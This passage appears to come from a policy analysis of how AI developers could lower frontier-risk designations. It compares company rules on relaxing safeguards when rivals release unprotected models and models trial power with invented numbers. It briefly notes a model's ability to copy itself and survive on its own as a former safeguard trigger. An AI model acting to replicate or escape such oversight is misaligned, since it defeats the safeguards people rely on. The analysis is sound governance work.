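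Some ratings are designed so that a rival's release is not a reason to lower them. OpenAI's High threshold in biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons compares it with the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release changes neither baseline, but it matters later, when the company decides how strong its safeguards have to be.

OpenAI may relax its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also satisfy three conditions:

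- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change;
- its own safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim.

Google DeepMind lists less protected rival models as one consideration among several, and attaches no such conditions there. Anthropic requires explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, if an argument about rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Its Risk Report must then compare its models and safeguards with competitors', and describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. OpenAI's conditions protect the public more directly, because board approval does not limit how far safeguards can fall.

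The argument about rivals is correct for one developer but can still lead to a bad result for everyone. Suppose two developers have equally capable models. Each developer loses 1 unit by using safeguards, and the expected harm without safeguards is 5 units (a 25% chance of a harm of 20). An attacker can use either model, so leaving even one unprotected creates the full expected harm.

| Who has safeguards | Cost of safeguards | Expected harm | Total |
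|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| One | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Neither | 0 | 5 | 5 |

If one developer has no safeguards, society saves money when the other drops its own, because the total cost is 5 rather than 6. But both would do better to keep them. If both developers follow OpenAI's third condition, neither can relax its safeguards below the other's, so the decline stops. The condition cannot stop a developer that never adopted it. Even so, a single developer's safeguards usually prevent some harm, because real attackers don't all switch models at once, and some would give up or make mistakes with a less familiar tool.

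#### A changed definition

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion and the levels Low and Medium from its framework, and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of areas for further research. Anthropic had made a similar change in October 2024. Until then, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would have triggered the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. After the change, it would trigger only more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought that the ability, at the level it had first set, required ASL-3.

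Changing a threshold can be right, since the old one may have been in the wrong place. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold for automated AI research is not met if AI tools greatly speed up the work while overall progress stays level or slows. This is reasonable because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration. But the clarification does not make any model safer, and outsiders may suspect that a company has changed a threshold because a model was about to reach it.

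A simple remedy is to rate current models under both the old and new definitions when the change takes effect. This would be especially useful at OpenAI, which Constantin reported was rewriting its framework in the same month that it suspected Astra was Critical.

### How much a reassuring trial proves

In the earlier invented example, 190 of the 750 models that failed a quick test, about 25%, were dangerous. Safeguards imposed a burden of 1 and averted a harm of 20, so the cutoff was 5%.

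Suppose the developer then runs a proper trial of each of the 750 models, comparing novices who use the model with novices who do not. A trial's *power* is the chance that it detects uplift from a dangerous model. Its false positive rate, the chance that it finds uplift from a harmless model, is 5%. A trial that finds no uplift "clears" the model. The trials clear 95% of the 560 harmless models, or 532, along with the dangerous models they miss.

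| Power of the trial | Dangerous models cleared | Harmless models cleared | Share of cleared models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 122 | 532 | 19% |
| 73% | 51 | 532 | 8.8% |
| 80% | 38 | 532 | 6.7% |
| 90% | 19 | 532 | 3.4% |

Researchers often plan for 80% power, which is not enough here because the cleared models are still above the 5% cutoff. Removing the safeguards from all 570 of them would save 570 but allow 760 in harm (38 × 20). With 90% power, removing the safeguards from 551 models would save 551 and allow 380 in harm, so the downgrade is worthwhile. Break-even power is about 85%.

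Raising the chance of detection from 80% to 90% halves the number of dangerous models that slip through, and usually takes about a third more participants. The top two rows use the Boston trial's chances of detecting a doubling and a tripling of the odds of success with 153 novices. In this example, a model would remain well above the cutoff even if a trial like that detected no effect.

Power also depends on how much uplift the trial is designed to detect. A trial with 90% power to detect a tripling can have very little power to detect an increase of a third. A developer that wants to lower a designation on this basis therefore has to specify, before the trial, how much uplift it would consider dangerous.

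### Should lowering be harder than raising?

The simple rule uses the same cutoff for adding and removing safeguards, which are worthwhile only above 5%. There are several reasons to require more than a drop below 5% before removing them.

Building classifiers and tightening security are upfront costs of safeguards, so only the running cost matters when deciding whether to remove them later. If keeping the safeguards costs half as much as introducing them, the cutoff for removal falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the trial with 90% power no longer justifies a downgrade.

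Removing a safeguard can also be harder to reverse than keeping it. A developer that keeps an unnecessary filter can remove it next month, but restoring a filter does not take back instructions the model gave while it was off. Publishing the weights after a downgrade would be irreversible.

A developer that can choose its evidence is more likely to clear a dangerous model, even if each trial is honest. Suppose it runs up to three independent trials, each with 80% power, and lowers the rating as soon as one finds no uplift. It would clear a dangerous model 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), and about 14% of the cleared models would be dangerous instead of 6.7%. To prevent this, the developer has to register the trials in advance and count all of them.

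But the bar for lowering a designation can also be too high. If a designation is permanent in practice, a company will hesitate to make one on thin evidence, and the precautionary designations of 2025 were all made on thin evidence. The downsides described above justify a moderately higher bar, but a much higher one would probably lead to fewer early designations.

### Tools added after release

A downgrade applies to a model as it was when tested, but users later connect it to better software, give it access to laboratory databases or find prompts that get more out of it. In the example, 551 models passed the trial with 90% power, and 19 of them were dangerous. If new tools made nine of the 532 harmless models dangerous, fewer than one in 50, the dangerous share would rise above 5% again.

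OpenAI's framework covers part of this problem. It calls for a new assessment if the old one no longer applies because the company has let users train the model further, published its weights or added significant features. Google DeepMind reassesses later versions of a model if they have improved enough to undermine its earlier case. Neither trigger applies when an outsider builds a tool for an unchanged model, although both companies say they also watch for developments after release.

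When a developer lowers a model's designation, it should state which tools and types of access the new designation assumes. "Below High without further training by users, and with tools no better than those in the trial" is more useful than "Below High" because the developer's staff can tell when to reassess the model.

### A workable procedure

None of the developers has a complete procedure for lowering a designation, but most of the parts exist. A developer could combine them in four steps:

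1. Set a review date when making the designation. Six months would match the EU's waiting period and the longest gap between Anthropic's Risk Reports. The designation should continue after that date unless somebody decides to lower it, so that a late review does not remove the safeguards by default.
2. State at the start what evidence would justify lowering it. For a biology designation this might be a registered trial with at least 90% power to detect a specified uplift, using a version of the model without safeguards.
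3. Have outsiders check the evidence before the decision.
4. Publish the reason, including which of the four grounds it relies on, which safeguards will change and what would bring the designation back.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, is a partial precedent for the second step. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it records foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its justification. It could as easily record the conditions that would make a precautionary designation unnecessary.

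The outside check can be short if it covers existing evidence and repeats only the quick tests. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report 18 days later. It tested several versions of the model, including one with no biological safeguards, which is the version that matters for a capability rating. In November, OpenAI began a pilot with four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. The pilot concerns alignment, safeguards and monitoring, but the same rules would suit an outside check of a proposed downgrade.

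### Objections to the procedure

One objection is that nobody can name the right evidence in advance. In October 2024 Anthropic gave up a similar approach, which relied on tests chosen beforehand, because those tests could miss new risks or turn out to be too cautious, and because its best tests changed too often. This is a good argument against naming an exact test and pass mark, but a weaker one against stating how strong the evidence has to be, since a requirement for 90% statistical power still makes sense when the test changes.

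Another objection is that the procedure is too slow to be useful, since the developer may replace a model before its trial ends. This is true for many models, and for those it makes sense to leave the designation alone until the developer retires the model. The procedure is worth the effort mainly where safeguards block a lot of legitimate work, as they do for security researchers, or where a developer wants to apply one result to a group of similar models. In the second case, the developer would have to show that the other models are no more capable than the one in the trial.

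If a developer published a detailed account of why a model cannot help with a weapon, attackers would learn which steps the model fails at and where to seek help instead. The developer can publish the ground for lowering the designation, the strength of the evidence and the verdict, and show the details only to the outside reviewers. Readers then have to trust those reviewers, who depend on the developer for access and often for future work. Anthropic's policy addresses part of this problem by barring reviewers with a financial interest in the company and requiring its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve their selection.

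The hardest objection to answer is that no company will want to use the procedure. If a developer lowers a designation and an attack follows, everyone will know who signed the decision. If it keeps an unnecessary designation, thousands of users will have harmless questions go unanswered, and few will ever know why. A review date forces someone to give a reason for keeping the safeguards, and users can then dispute that reason, but it does not remove the imbalance.
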